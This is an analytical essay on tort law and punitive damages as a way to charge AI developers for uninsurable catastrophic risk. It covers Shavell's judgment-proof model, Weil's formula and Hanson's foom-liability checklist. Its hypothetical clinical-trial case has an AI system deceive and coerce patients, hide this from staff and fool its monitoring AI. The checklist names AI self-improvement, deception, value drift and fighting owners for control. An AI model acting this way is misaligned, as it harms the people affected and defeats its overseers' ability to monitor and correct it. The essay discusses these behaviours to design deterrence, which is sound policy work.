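# Charging for uninsurable AI catastrophes through damages for smaller, related harms

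## Why the threat of a lawsuit does not cover the largest harms

A tort is a civil wrong, other than a breach of contract, in which one person or company injures another and the victim can sue for money. Car crashes are the most familiar case, but tort law also covers punches, trespass, botched surgery and defective products. It applies to companies that build artificial intelligence too. Ramakrishnan notes in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, a 2026 article in the *Yale Journal on Regulation*, that American courts have begun to hear their first major batch of tort suits over AI models, several of them about chatbots and suicide.

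Lawsuits for damages compensate victims and, at least in theory, deter harm, because a company that expects to pay for the injuries it causes has a reason to cause fewer. The theory holds reasonably well for injuries of ordinary size but fails for catastrophes, because no company can pay more than it has, and any harm beyond that amount costs it nothing extra.

### Damages and fault

A victim who wins a tort suit normally receives compensatory damages, which is money to make up for the harm suffered. The ideal amount would leave the victim indifferent between being injured and paid, and never having been injured. Lost wages are fairly easy to calculate. For pain and suffering, a jury hears from experts and sets an amount. Punitive damages are added to punish the defendant or deter others, and American courts mostly reserve them for malicious or reckless conduct.

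The rule of liability determines whether the defendant owes anything. Under negligence, the victim must prove that the defendant failed to take reasonable care. Under strict liability, the victim need only prove that the defendant caused the harm. Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro Law in New York who has written several pieces on how these rules apply to AI, illustrates the difference with everyday examples. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, he points out that when an SUV driver runs someone over, the court asks whether the driver was speeding, texting or drunk, but not whether the driver needed such a large car or whether the trip was worth the risk to others on the road. Someone who blasts rock with dynamite or keeps a pet tiger is strictly liable, and must pay for any resulting harm no matter how careful they were.

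Under a negligence rule, an AI developer is in the same position as the SUV driver. If it ran the standard tests and installed the standard safeguards before releasing a model, it will probably escape liability when somebody gets around those safeguards, even if its engineers knew they were weak. The court is unlikely to ask whether the company should have released the model at all. For this reason, Weil wants strict liability for frontier AI (the most capable systems). The Future of Life Institute (2026), a campaign group, has drafted a model bill to impose it.

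### How the prospect of paying makes a firm careful

An externality is a cost that falls on someone outside a transaction. In an April 2024 podcast interview, AXRP's *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*, Weil gave the example of OpenAI selling a customer a product that may hurt a third person who had no say in the sale. The price leaves that risk out, so the seller and the buyer both take too much of it. Making them bear the cost themselves is called internalising it. A tax does this better than lawsuits for exhaust fumes, which do a little harm to a great many people. A lawsuit works well when a car hits a pedestrian, because the victim and the culprit are both easy to find.

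Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, set the firm's decision out as a small model. Let *x* be the cost of the care that a firm takes, *p*(*x*) the probability of an accident at that level of care, and *L* the harm if the accident happens. The total cost to society is then

*x* + *p*(*x*) × *L*

that is, the cost of care plus the expected harm that remains. More care costs more but makes the accident less likely. The sum is smallest at the point where one more dollar of care would prevent exactly one dollar of expected harm. A firm under strict liability that can pay *L* in full faces the same sum as society does, so it chooses that level of care of its own accord, and no official has to tell it which precautions to buy.

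In a hypothetical case, a warehouse fire would do $10 million of damage to the neighbours. A $50,000 sprinkler system would cut the chance of a fire from 2% to 1%, preventing $100,000 of expected harm. An owner who would have to pay for the damage, and has the $10 million to do so, would install the sprinklers.

### The judgment-proof problem

Now suppose the owner has only $3 million. The fire would do the same damage, but he can lose at most $3 million, so the sprinklers save him only $30,000 in expected payments, and he leaves them out. Lawyers call such a defendant judgment-proof because he cannot pay the full judgment a court enters against him.

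In Shavell's model, a firm whose assets *y* are less than the harm *L* minimises *x* + *p*(*x*) × *y* rather than *x* + *p*(*x*) × *L*, assuming that it cares only about its average outcome. The full size of the harm therefore does not affect its decision. In Shavell's example, an injurer with $30,000 treats a liability of $100,000 exactly as he would treat one of $30,000. Care rises with assets, and an injurer with few enough assets takes no care.

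The second distortion affects the choice of whether to take up a dangerous activity at all. Shavell imagines an electric utility with assets of $100 million that is considering building a nuclear plant, where an accident could cost billions. The utility may build the plant only because it would never have to pay more than $100 million, and may then spend too little on safety.

Injurers have less reason to buy liability insurance because they can lose no more than their assets. If the injurer with $30,000 insured the full $100,000 liability, 70% of his premium would cover losses he would not otherwise bear. In the model, a firm that is not risk-averse buys no insurance.

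The gap is far wider for AI because the harms are so much larger. Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, imagines a system whose deployment carries a 0.2% chance of an uninsurable catastrophe that would cause $1 trillion of harm on average. The expected harm is therefore $2 billion. Weil doesn't specify the developer's size, so suppose it could pay at most $10 billion, including insurance. Its expected payment is then at most 0.2% of $10 billion, or $20 million, which is 1% of the expected harm.

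Suppose another six months of testing would halve the risk but cost this developer $200 million in salaries, computing and delayed sales. The testing would prevent $1 billion of expected harm, so society should want it done. But it would save the developer only $10 million in expected damages, so liability alone will not persuade the company to wait. A company with $100 billion to lose would have a somewhat stronger incentive, but its expected payment would still be only a tenth of the expected harm.

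The developer also has no financial reason to prefer a smaller catastrophe to a larger one. Ramakrishnan gives the example of a developer that has less than $1 trillion and can release a model in two ways. One carries a 1% risk of $1 trillion in property damage, and the other is more profitable but carries a 1% risk of $5 trillion. Under strict liability, the developer would lose everything in either disaster, so it chooses the more profitable release. That choice raises the expected harm from $10 billion to $50 billion but doesn't change what the developer expects to pay in damages.

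Ramakrishnan uses this case to argue for negligence, and Shavell had similarly concluded that the problem is milder under that rule. A firm that meets the standard of reasonable care owes nothing, so the last step up to the standard removes its whole liability, whereas under strict liability the same step only makes paying a little less likely. Even a firm that could cover only part of the harm may therefore find it worthwhile to comply. However, this result depends on how care is modelled. MacMinn (2002), in *On the Judgment Proof Problem*, noted that Shavell treats care as effort with no monetary cost, so it uses up none of the assets that a court could later seize. MacMinn found that where precautions do cost money, strict liability produces more care than negligence. Much of what an AI developer can do to reduce risk costs money, so this argument for negligence looks weaker. As in the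 SUV driver example, negligence also strengthens the incentive to meet a standard that a court can name, but does little about dangers for which nobody yet knows the right precaution. Neither rule removes the ceiling on what a firm can pay, and the dispute is only about how well each works beneath it.

Shavell reviewed the standard remedies in 1986. A government can make firms buy insurance, require a minimum level of assets, or let victims also sue a parent company or shareholders. Each has drawbacks. Compulsory insurance can make a firm less careful if the insurer cannot observe the firm's precautions. A minimum-assets rule can shut out firms that ought to be allowed to operate, a warning Shavell repeated in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (2005). His 1986 paper gives the example of a chemical plant that could do several million dollars of damage but, because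 accidents are rare, has an expected cost of only about $100,000. An owner willing to pay that $100,000 should be free to run the plant, but a rule requiring $2 million in assets might stop him.

These remedies all work by bringing the money available closer to the size of the harm. They may still be worth using for a chemical plant, because some insurer or parent company can cover a few million dollars. For a harm of $1 trillion or more, there may be no one with enough money to make up the difference. Shavell also listed safety regulation and criminal penalties, which do not depend on the firm's assets in the same way, but those are alternatives to charging the firm for the harm.

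### Three kinds of uninsurable harm

A court can deal directly with compensable harm, meaning harm small enough that the court can order payment and the defendant or its insurer can pay. Weil calls such harm "practically compensable". All other harm is uninsurable, and in the AXRP interview he described three ways a harm can be uninsurable.

Human extinction is the extreme case, because nobody would be left to sue or be sued. As Weil grants, the people who run an AI company have a personal reason to avoid it, since they would die too. But their deaths would be a tiny part of a loss that includes eight billion people and all the generations that would have followed.

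A disaster short of extinction could leave many survivors but no working courts, so they would be unable to sue even if they knew which company was to blame.

The remaining kind is purely financial. The courts are open and the victims win, but the company cannot pay. Weil usually gives the example of a system that kills a million people. American regulators value a statistical life at roughly $10 million when they weigh the costs and benefits of safety rules, which would put those deaths at $10 trillion. Tort awards run somewhat lower, partly because courts do not count what a life was worth to the person who lost it, but no plausible adjustment would bring the total down to an amount any company could pay.

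The expected payment of $20 million calculated above is a ceiling, and it applies only to the financial kind, where the company loses everything it has. For extinction or social collapse, the expected payment is zero, because no court will ever collect it. A developer whose worst risks are of these two kinds is therefore even less exposed to lawsuits than the 1% figure suggests.

Weil distinguishes all of this from harms, whatever their size, for which nobody has a legal claim. Election interference is one of his examples. A company might easily afford to pay for such harm, but no victim has a right to collect.

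### Where the line falls

The financial kind of uninsurability requires a threshold for the size of the harm. Weil told the podcast AXRP that his academic paper on the subject, which Ramakrishnan lists as forthcoming in the *Oregon Law Review* in 2027, set the threshold at $1 trillion. He added that, as he understood it, insurance policies at the time topped out at around $10 billion. AXRP's host, Daniel Filan, calculated that a $10 billion policy would cover about 1,000 deaths at the value regulators place on a life, but not 10,000, and Weil agreed with the order of magnitude.

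Suppose the line is set at $1 trillion and a developer has $10 billion of cover and few assets of its own. The law would class a $200 billion harm as compensable and leave it to ordinary damages, but the developer could pay only a twentieth of them. If the line is too low, the developer would pay in advance for the risk of a harm that it could have paid for in full afterwards, and it would pay again if the harm happened.

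Weil suggests letting the line move. A court would start by assuming that it lies towards the lower end, and a developer could raise it by showing that it could get more cover. If it showed that it could take out a $100 billion policy, for example, its line would become $100 billion, and ordinary compensatory damages would handle everything below that. This puts the burden of proof on the developer, which is best able to meet it. It also gives the developer a reason to look for more insurance, a reason that Shavell's judgment-proof firm lacks. Weil presented the idea as provisional, though, and said that the limits of insurability needed more study before anyone could fully implement the scheme.

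Weil's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (January 2024) proposed a way to charge AI developers for the risk of harms too large to insure. When an AI system causes a compensable harm in a way that could have ended in catastrophe, the court would add punitive damages. It would base them on the probability of uninsurable harm multiplied by the size of that harm, as a reasonable developer would have estimated them when it trained or deployed the system. The developer would pay for the risk through lawsuits over smaller harms, while victims can still sue, courts can still hear their cases and there is still money to collect.

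## How the extra damages are calculated

Weil illustrates the award with an imaginary case in which an AI system running a clinical trial of a risky new drug can't find enough volunteers by honest means. It deceives some patients and coerces others into joining instead of reporting the problem to its supervisors. It hides this from the staff and fools the less capable but more trusted AI system that monitors it. The drug makes the patients seriously ill. If 100 patients each suffer $100,000 of harm and sue, their compensatory damages come to $10 million.

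The system was misaligned (it wasn't doing what its deployers wanted), and this was discovered through 100 injuries rather than a million deaths. The harm may have been limited because the system's goals were narrow or it planned only a short way ahead, but its deployers could not have counted on that. Weil's figures in the previous section give this system a 0.2% chance of causing a $1 trillion catastrophe, so the uninsurable risk, *N*, is $2 billion. The developer clearly owes the $10 million, and the formulas below are different ways of deciding how much more it should pay.

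Each formula is easiest to follow if we assume, generously, that the small incident is certain to happen, every victim sues and wins, and the developer can pay whatever the court orders.

### Making up for the cases that never reach court

Economists had a formula for punitive damages long before anyone applied the idea to AI. Polinsky and Shavell (1998), in *Punitive Damages*, argued that courts should ordinarily award them if, and only if, the injurer had a significant chance of escaping liability for the harm. If *H* is the harm and *p* is the probability that the injurer has to pay for it, total damages should be

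*H* / *p*

Here *p* is the chance that a firm pays for harm it has already done, whereas in Shavell's model of care it was the chance of an accident.

Suppose a factory dumps waste into a river. Each discharge does $10 million of damage, but investigators can trace only one in four to the factory. When they trace one, the court should order the factory to pay $10 million divided by 1/4, or $40 million, of which $10 million is compensatory and $30 million is punitive. On average, over four discharges, the factory does $40 million of damage and pays $40 million in one lawsuit. If *H* is the harm from a discharge and *p* is the chance that it is traced, the factory's expected payment per discharge is *p* × (*H* / *p*), or *H*. The factory therefore has the same reason to prevent the next discharge as it would if investigators traced every one and it paid only compensatory damages.

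Extra damages are justified only if the factory might escape liability. A factory that was always caught and still had to pay $40 million per discharge would be willing to spend up to $40 million to prevent $10 million of damage. The formula treats *p* as fixed, but it may change with the size of the award. A larger award gives victims more reason to sue and the factory more reason to hide the evidence.

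Punitive damages of this sort don't depend on anyone deserving punishment. Polinsky and Shavell treat punishment as a separate goal, and they doubt that punitive damages against corporations achieve it, because the culpable employees often escape while shareholders and customers pay. That matters less for deterrence, which aims to make the firm bear the cost of the harm and include it in its prices. Calandrillo (2012) concluded that courts should award punitive damages even without egregious behaviour when a defendant has previously escaped liability, whether on purpose or by luck.

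An AI developer that ran a 0.2% risk of catastrophe without causing one has also been lucky. But Polinsky and Shavell's formula can't be applied directly to its case, because the multiplier only works if the missing judgments are for the same sort of harm as the one in court. A court can use the damage from one discharge to estimate the damage from the other three, but it can't use the patients' injuries to estimate the size of a catastrophe.

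If the court applies the formula to those injuries, *H* is $10 million and *p* is 1, because every patient sues and wins. Total damages are then $10 million, and there are no extra damages. If the court applies the formula to the catastrophe instead, *p* is zero for extinction or social collapse, so the formula divides by zero and gives no answer. There would also be no judgment to enlarge. The court could choose a multiplier of 201 to turn $10 million into the correct total of $2.01 billion, but the injuries provide no basis for that number. If the same system had injured 1,000 patients in the same way, that multiplier would produce $20.1 billion, although the chance of catastrophe had not changed.

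The principle behind the multiplier survives, which is that a firm's expected payment should equal the harm it expects to cause. Deploying the system created $10 million of compensable harm and $2 billion of uninsurable risk. Ordinary damages cover the $10 million, so the court has to add the $2 billion as a sum of its own. If the award follows the risk accurately, the developer will choose the level of care *x* that minimises

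*x* + *C*(*x*) + *N*(*x*)

where *C* is the compensable harm and *N* the uninsurable risk that remain at that level of care. This is also the total cost to society. Without the added sum, the developer leaves out nearly all of *N*.

The charge differs from the river example in a second way, which some readers will find harder to accept. The three untraced discharges did actual damage, but the $2 billion is for harm that nobody has suffered, and most developers who pay such a sum will never cause a catastrophe. The charge works like an insurance premium. If 500 developers each ran a 0.2% risk of a $1 trillion disaster, on average one disaster would follow, and their 500 payments of $2 billion would add up to $1 trillion.

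### Hanson's checklist

The economist Robin Hanson (2023), in *Foom Liability*, proposed a way to charge AI owners for near misses without requiring an estimate of *N*. Daniel Filan said on AXRP that, as far as he knew, it was the only earlier discussion of a scheme like Weil's.

"Foom" is slang for a scenario in which a self-improving AI system makes a huge, secret advance and quickly becomes vastly more capable. Its values change along the way, its owners notice nothing until it can resist them, and it then kills everyone. Hanson is less worried about this than many people. He wanted a policy that would bring large benefits if the risk was high and impose little burden if it was low, so that people who disagreed about the risk could still agree on the policy.

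Hanson argues that a full AI disaster requires so many things to happen that failures that stop partway should be much more common. An AI might try to hide its plans and fail, or escape its owners but lack the range of abilities to do lasting damage. If owners have to pay heavily for these near misses, and more heavily for closer ones, their efforts to avoid them should also make the full disaster less likely. Hanson would impose strict liability for such harms and require owners to carry insurance. Eliezer Yudkowsky, whom Hanson calls the "top foom doomer", replied that he could see the regime helping if governments enforced it worldwide.

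The formula is

*D* = (*M* + *H*) × *F*ᵏ

where *D* is the damages, *H* is the harm to the victims, *M* is a fixed sum greater than zero, and *F* is a number greater than one. The exponent *k*, which Hanson writes as *N*, counts how many of eight conditions contributed to the harm:

- the AI was improving itself
- it was acting as an agent
- it had a wide scope of tasks
- it deceived people intentionally
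- its owners monitored it negligently
- its values had changed greatly
- it fought its owners for control of itself
- it stole property that did not belong to its owners

Each condition that applies multiplies the award by *F*.

The post is ambiguous about whether *D* is the whole award or an extra on top of compensation. Hanson introduces the formula as a way to "add punitive damages", which suggests an extra, but he defines *D* as "the damages owed", which suggests the total. The total is the better reading. If none of the eight conditions applies, *D* is *M* + *H*, which already covers the victims' loss plus the fixed sum. If *D* came on top of compensation, the owner would pay more than twice the harm even for an accident with no danger signs, which would be odd in a policy meant to cost little when the risk is low. A note Hanson added in June 2024 doesn't settle the matter. He wrote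 that the victims should receive not much more than *D* and that the rest should go to "a much more diffuse recipient". If *D* is the total, there is no rest, so he probably meant *H*.

Hanson did not set values for *M* and *F*. If *M* is $1 million and *F* is 2, the total damages in the clinical trial case are ($1 million + $10 million) × 2², or $44 million, of which $34 million is punitive. The exponent is 2 because two of the conditions, acting as an agent and intentionally deceiving people, clearly contributed to the harm.

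The patients' lawyers would ask for more. The owners had a monitor and the system fooled it, which may or may not count as negligent monitoring. The system also hid its conduct from the staff, which might count as fighting them for control. And it might count as having a wide scope of tasks because it could do many jobs, even though it had been given only one. If the jury accepts all three points, *k* rises to 5 and the total to $352 million, eight times as much on the same facts.

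Many of the conditions are matters of degree, and in the AXRP interview Weil doubted that anyone could apply the formula to a system that was "sorta kinda self-improving". He also found the exponent arbitrary and saw no good reason to weight the conditions equally. With *F* = 2, negligent monitoring and an AI fighting its owners for control each double the award, though the second is surely stronger evidence that the system could have caused a catastrophe.

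As Weil recalled it, Hanson wanted a formula to limit the discretion of judges and juries. Weil could see the value of that, but he thought most of the discretion would return when a jury had to decide which conditions applied. Because the number of conditions is an exponent, the damages depend heavily on those decisions and on whether the jury counts one incident or two. With the same *M* and *F*, a single incident with $10 million of harm and four conditions costs the owner $176 million, while two incidents with $5 million of harm and two conditions each cost $48 million in total, so the owner's lawyers would always argue that there were two.

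The fixed sum *M* prevents an owner from paying little just because a dangerous incident happened to do little damage. If an AI stole $10,000 in an incident with five danger signs, its owner would pay only $320,000 with *M* at zero, but about $32 million with *M* at $1 million.

Hanson's formula also requires no estimate of the probability of catastrophe, which for him was the point. He hoped that people who accepted the general idea could "just argue over the particular values" of *M* and *F*. But it's hard to see how they could choose those values without some view of the risk. If they wanted the clinical trial to cost the developer the full $2.01 billion and counted three danger signs, *F* would have to be about 5.7. The same $10 million of harm with all eight signs would then cost around $12 trillion. A legislature that chose *F* = 2 instead would have made a judgment about how likely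 catastrophe is, even if nobody said so.

### Weil's formula

Weil starts from *N* and divides it among the people whom the system hurt. His post *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages* gives each plaintiff's share of the punitive damages as

*S* = *N* × (*CP* / *CT*) × (*EP* / *EA*)

The terms are as follows.

- *N* is the uninsurable risk that the defendant created, judged at the time of training or deployment.
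- *CP* is the plaintiff's compensatory damages.
- *CT* is the total compensable harm from the defendant's conduct. Weil describes it both as the harm expected in advance and as the harm actually done, but the two are the same while the incident is certain.
- *EP* is the elasticity of the uninsurable risk with respect to the plaintiff's injury.
- *EA* is the average elasticity across all the compensable harms.

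Elasticity measures how much precautions against a small harm also reduce the risk of the large one. If precautions that halve the plaintiff's expected harm also halve the uninsurable risk, the elasticity is 1. If they cut the uninsurable risk by only 10%, it is 0.2.

In the clinical trial, *N* is $2 billion. Each patient suffered $100,000 of the $10 million in total harm, so *CP* / *CT* is 1/100. All the injuries happened in the same way, so *EP* and *EA* are equal and their ratio is 1. Each patient therefore receives 1/100 of $2 billion, or $20 million, on top of the $100,000 in compensation. The developer pays $2.01 billion in total.

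Under the formula, the developer saves far more by reducing the risk of catastrophe than by merely reducing the small harms. Suppose doctors watched the patients more closely and halved their injuries. Compensatory damages would fall from $10 million to $5 million, but the developer would still pay $2 billion in punitive damages because each patient's share of the total would stay the same. If the developer instead halved the chance of catastrophe, punitive damages would fall by $1 billion, even if the patients were hurt just as badly. That saving would easily justify the six months of testing, which would cost $200 million and which the developer had too little reason to do under ordinary liability.

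Weil notes that, as an exception, a developer that eliminated all compensable harms would pay no punitive damages, because there would be no plaintiff to collect them. This gives developers a strong reason to prevent the last few injuries, whether or not doing so makes a catastrophe less likely.

*N* covers every kind of uninsurable outcome, and the least likely of them can account for most of it. In the AXRP interview, Weil mentioned a system with a 0.01% chance of killing a million people and a 0.0001% chance of wiping out humanity. He didn't work out the total expected harm. At the regulators' figure of $10 million per life, it is roughly $1 billion from the first outcome plus $80 billion from extinction, even if the court counts only the eight billion people now alive. If this system had run the clinical trial, *N* would be $81 billion and each patient would be due $810 million.

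Even at $20 million, the award is 200 times what the patient lost. Deterrence depends only on how much the developer pays, so the money could go to somebody else. Hanson's diffuse recipient is one suggestion. Weil discusses diverting part of the punitive damages into an AI safety fund, which would require legislation. The patients would still need to keep a fair amount, because proving the size of *N* would take expensive expert witnesses, and a patient who stood to gain nothing from the punitive award would have no reason to pay for them.

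The shares add up to *N* only if every victim sues. If 50 of the patients never learn that the AI system deceived them, the other 50 would collect $20 million each, and the developer would escape half of the charge. Polinsky and Shavell's multiplier works well here because the missing judgments are for the same sort of harm as the ones in court. Dividing each award by one half raises it to $40 million and brings the total back to $2 billion. A court could get the same result by counting in *CT* only the harm to the patients who sue.

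Separate juries could also overcharge the developer by each making it pay for the whole of *N*. The fraction *CP* / *CT* prevents this if all the juries use the same figures. Weil expects that a developer would withdraw a system after such a failure, and that courts would deal separately with the risks of any modified version. The developer would then pay a single charge for each version, divided among all that version's victims.

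### When the injuries are of different kinds

In the clinical trial, the ratio *EP* / *EA* makes no difference because every injury has the same elasticity. The example from here on differs from Weil's, to show the ratio's effect. Suppose 20 of the patients joined only because the system coerced them, and each suffered $300,000 of harm, for a total of $6 million. The other 80 joined freely, but the system misread a dosage table and did each of them $50,000 of harm, for a total of $4 million. Training the system not to coerce people would do a lot to prevent a catastrophe, so the elasticity for the first group is 1. Teaching it to read tables would help much less, so the elasticity for the second group is 0.25. *N* is still $2 billion.

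The average elasticity, weighted by damages, is (6 × 1 + 4 × 0.25) / 10, or 0.7. The coerced patients together receive

$2 billion × 0.6 × (1 / 0.7) = about $1.71 billion

and the patients with the wrong dose receive

$2 billion × 0.4 × (0.25 / 0.7) = about $0.29 billion

which adds up to $2 billion. For each dollar of harm, a coerced patient gets four times as much in punitive damages as one who had the wrong dose, because the elasticity is four times as high.

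Weil calls *EA* an average but doesn't say how to weight it, and the choice greatly affects the total. A jury might reasonably take the midpoint of the two elasticities, or average them over the 100 patients.

| How the jury averages the elasticities | *EA* | Coerced patients | Wrong-dose patients | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted by damages | 0.70 | $1.71 billion | $0.29 billion | $2.00 billion |
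| Midpoint of the two | 0.625 | $1.92 billion | $0.32 billion | $2.24 billion |
| Averaged over patients | 0.40 | $3.00 billion | $0.50 billion | $3.50 billion |

Averaging over patients overcharges the developer by 75%. It would undercharge the developer if the injuries with high elasticity were the small and numerous ones. The reason is easy to see when the awards are added together. If the plaintiffs' damages are *C*₁, *C*₂ and so on, and the elasticities are *E*₁, *E*₂ and so on, the total is

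*N* × (*C*₁*E*₁ + *C*₂*E*₂ + …) / (*CT* × *EA*)

This equals *N* only when *EA* is the average weighted by damages, (*C*₁*E*₁ + *C*₂*E*₂ + …) / *CT*. Since the aim is to charge the developer *N*, Weil must need this average, and a statute based on his formula should specify it.

### When every elasticity is low

Because the formula divides *EP* by *EA*, only the ratio between them matters. If precautions against both kinds of injury did very little to prevent a catastrophe, so that the elasticities were 0.1 and 0.025 instead of 1 and 0.25, the awards would still be $1.71 billion and $0.29 billion. Where all the injuries are of one kind, as in the original clinical trial, the elasticity cancels out. The ratio determines how *N* is divided among the claimants but doesn't reduce *N* itself.

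The formula Weil published puts no weight on the overall level of elasticity, which doesn't match how he described his scheme in an online discussion. There he wrote that punitive damages would be available only to the extent that the most cost-effective precautions against the small harm would also tend to reduce the uninsurable risk. He was answering the worry that companies would work hard to eliminate warning shots and do very little about catastrophe, and he said the formula should therefore put heavy weight on elasticity.

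One way to make the formula fit the description is to multiply by *EP* alone. With elasticities of 1 and 0.25, the two groups would then receive $1.2 billion and $0.2 billion. With elasticities of 0.1 and 0.025, they would receive a tenth as much, $140 million in all.

Which version is better depends on what the developer can do. If the elasticity in the original trial, with one kind of injury, is 0.1, the published formula produces punitive damages of $2 billion and the alternative $200 million. If the small incident is bound to happen, the published formula is right, because under the alternative the developer would skip the $200 million round of testing that halves the chance of catastrophe. That testing saves the developer $1 billion under the published formula but only $100 million under the alternative.

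But suppose the developer could also spend $500 million on a screening system that prevents all the patients' injuries without changing the chance of catastrophe. Society would gain $10 million from preventing the injuries. Under the published formula, the developer would save $2.01 billion, so it would buy the system and waste almost all of the money. Under the alternative, it would save $210 million and would not buy the system. So neither formula gives the developer the right incentive in both situations, and a low elasticity weakens the scheme under either.

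### How much to leave to the jury

Weil's formula gives a definite award once the jury has a number for each term, but he accepts that several of those numbers are very hard to estimate. Hanson's formula has inputs that are easier to estimate, but it measures the wrong thing. Filan asked Weil about a compromise, in which researchers would spend a year looking for a checklist that roughly reproduced the results of Weil's formula. The awards would be less accurate, but developers could predict them more easily.

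Weil thought that such a checklist would be very valuable but that nobody yet had the technical knowledge to write it. He also thought judges were unlikely to order juries to follow an outside expert's formula, though an expert witness could present it and a jury could take it into account. If a legislature wrote the formula into a statute, however, juries would have to apply it. Filan compared a statutory formula to mandatory minimum sentences, which he thought judges disliked. Weil agreed that such rules were crude, and said that nothing as simple as a fixed minimum for each offence would work for estimating the risk from an AI system.

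## When small incidents are rare or the award is too large to pay

Damages in the clinical trial were easy to set because the patients were certain to be hurt and the developer could pay whatever the court ordered. In practice, a deployed system may never hurt anyone in this way, and its developer has limited money. If the incident is uncertain, the correct award is larger than $2 billion and can easily be more than the developer can pay. The calculations below follow from Weil's formula, but only those attributed to him are his.

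### Dividing by the chance of an incident

Weil's formula divides each plaintiff's damages by *CT*. *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages* describes *CT* both as the harm expected in advance and as the harm actually done, which are very different numbers when the incident is uncertain.

Let *q* be the incident probability, the chance that a compensable incident occurs and leads to a judgment before any catastrophe. Suppose *q* is 10% for the clinical trial. If there is a judgment, the harm actually done, *CT*, is $10 million, and the 100 patients together receive *N*, or $2 billion. But there is a 90% chance that the developer pays nothing because there is no judgment, so when it decides whether to deploy the system, it expects to pay only *qN*, or $200 million. Halving the chance of catastrophe would save it $100 million, which is less than the $200 million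 cost of six months of testing, so it would again skip the testing.

If *CT* is the expected harm, it is 10% of $10 million, or $1 million. Each patient's $100,000 is then a tenth of *CT*, so each receives a tenth of *N*, and the 100 patients together receive $20 billion. A 10% chance of paying $20 billion is an expected payment of $2 billion, which is the right charge. In general, the award has to be

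*N* / *q*

With *q* at 1%, it would be $200 billion. This is Polinsky and Shavell's multiplier again, except that *q* accounts for incidents that never happen as well as for injurers who escape liability.

Weil says he wants developers to expect to pay roughly as much as the harm they expect to cause, which requires *N* / *q*. His worked example in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, which awards each patient $20 million, doesn't mention *q* and is correct only if the incident was certain. He was clearer in a July 2025 podcast interview, The Cognitive Revolution's *Liability for AI Harms*, where he said that if the most anyone could insure was $1 trillion, charging for a 1-in-1,000 chance of a $10 trillion catastrophe would take a 1% chance of a warning shot. The uninsurable risk in that example is $10 billion, which reaches the $1 trillion limit only when divided by 1%,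 so he probably intends *N* / *q*.

Dividing by *q* means that a developer whose incident had a one-in-a-hundred chance of happening would owe ten times as much as one whose incident had a one-in-ten chance. The first developer's lawyers would therefore have an odd incentive to argue that the system had always been quite likely to hurt people, while also denying that the company was reckless to deploy it.

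The division also gives the developer no reason to waste money on preventing only small incidents. If a screening system cuts the chance of an incident from 10% to 5% but doesn't reduce the risk of catastrophe, the award doubles to $40 billion and the expected payment stays at $2 billion. But this assumes that the developer could pay $40 billion.

### What the developer can pay

Let *A* be the collectable limit, the most that the developer and its insurers could pay in punitive damages. The developer pays the full award, *N* / *q*, only if it is no more than *A*, so *q* must be at least *N* / *A*. If the uninsurable risk is $2 billion and the limit is $10 billion, the chance of an incident must be at least 20%. If the limit is $100 billion, the chance must be at least 2%.

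If incidents are rarer than that, the developer loses *A* when one occurs, so its expected payment is *qA*. The table shows the results for the clinical trial with a limit of $10 billion, leaving out compensatory damages.

| Chance of an incident (*q*) | Full award (*N* / *q*) | Amount collected | Expected payment | Saved by halving the risk of catastrophe | Saved by halving the chance of an incident |
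|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | $4 billion | $4 billion | $2 billion | $1 billion | Nothing |
| 10% | $20 billion | $10 billion | $1 billion | Nothing | $500 million |
| 1% | $200 billion | $10 billion | $100 million | Nothing | $50 million |

Even in the bottom row, the developer expects to pay $100 million under the scheme, five times the $20 million it would expect to lose through ordinary liability for the catastrophe itself. That might be enough to stop it from deploying a system with small profits.

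However, the last two columns show that the developer's incentives change once it can't pay the full award. When the chance of an incident is 50%, it saves on punitive damages by making catastrophe less likely, but not by making small incidents rarer. At 10% and 1%, the reverse is true if it halves either risk. When *q* is 10%, halving the risk of catastrophe lowers the correct award from $20 billion to $10 billion, but the developer loses $10 billion either way because it can't pay more. Halving the chance of an incident instead saves it $500 million, even if catastrophe is as likely as ever. The screening system is then worth paying for, and the six months of testing is not, unless the testing also prevents small incidents.

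Weil noted that a developer could escape punitive damages by eliminating compensable harm altogether. With a limit on the damages that can be collected, the developer starts to benefit well before eliminating such harm. In this example, it benefits as soon as the chance of an incident drops below 20%.

A court could partly fix this by awarding less. Suppose *q* is 10% and the law fixes the award in advance at 5 × *N* rather than 10 × *N*. The award is then $10 billion, the most the developer can pay, so its expected payment is still $1 billion. But if the developer halves the risk of catastrophe, the award falls to $5 billion and its expected payment falls by $500 million, more than enough to justify the testing. The smaller multiplier works better than the theoretically correct one because the award still varies with the risk. However, it undercharges the developer and still rewards measures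 that only make small incidents rarer.

In the Cognitive Revolution interview, Weil said that developers might not need to bear the whole risk if the precautions society wanted from them were cheap. The host, Nathan Labenz, thought they often were. He recalled that Anthropic had added a classifier that made dangerous biological answers at least ten times rarer and raised computing costs by less than 10%. A developer that bears only 5% of a risk will still buy any precaution that prevents more than $20 of expected harm for each dollar it costs. But this works only if the developer's payment falls when the risk does. When *q* is 10%, a precaution that made catastrophe ten times less likely would reduce the award from $20 billion to $2 billion and save the developer $800 million. When *q* is 1%, the same precaution would leave the award at $20 billion, still twice what the developer could pay,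 so its payment would not fall. The developer would then not buy even a very cheap precaution unless it also made small incidents less likely or noticeably reduced the developer's ordinary liability.

### How common warning shots have to be

In *Your AI Breaks It?*, Weil wrote that if there were 1,000 warning shots for every uninsurable catastrophe, punitive damages could deal with harms up to 1,000 times the maximum insurable value. With only ten warning shots per catastrophe, punitive damages probably could not deal with the most extreme risks.

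This is the same condition as *N* / *q* ≤ *A*. If *P* is the probability of a catastrophe and *H* is its size, then *N* is *P* × *H*, and the condition becomes

*q* / *P* ≥ *H* / *A*

If the catastrophe causes 100 times more damage than the developer can pay for, the small incident has to be at least 100 times as likely as the catastrophe. In the clinical trial, a $1 trillion catastrophe is 100 times the $10 billion limit and has a probability of 0.2%, so the small incident must again have a probability of at least 20%.

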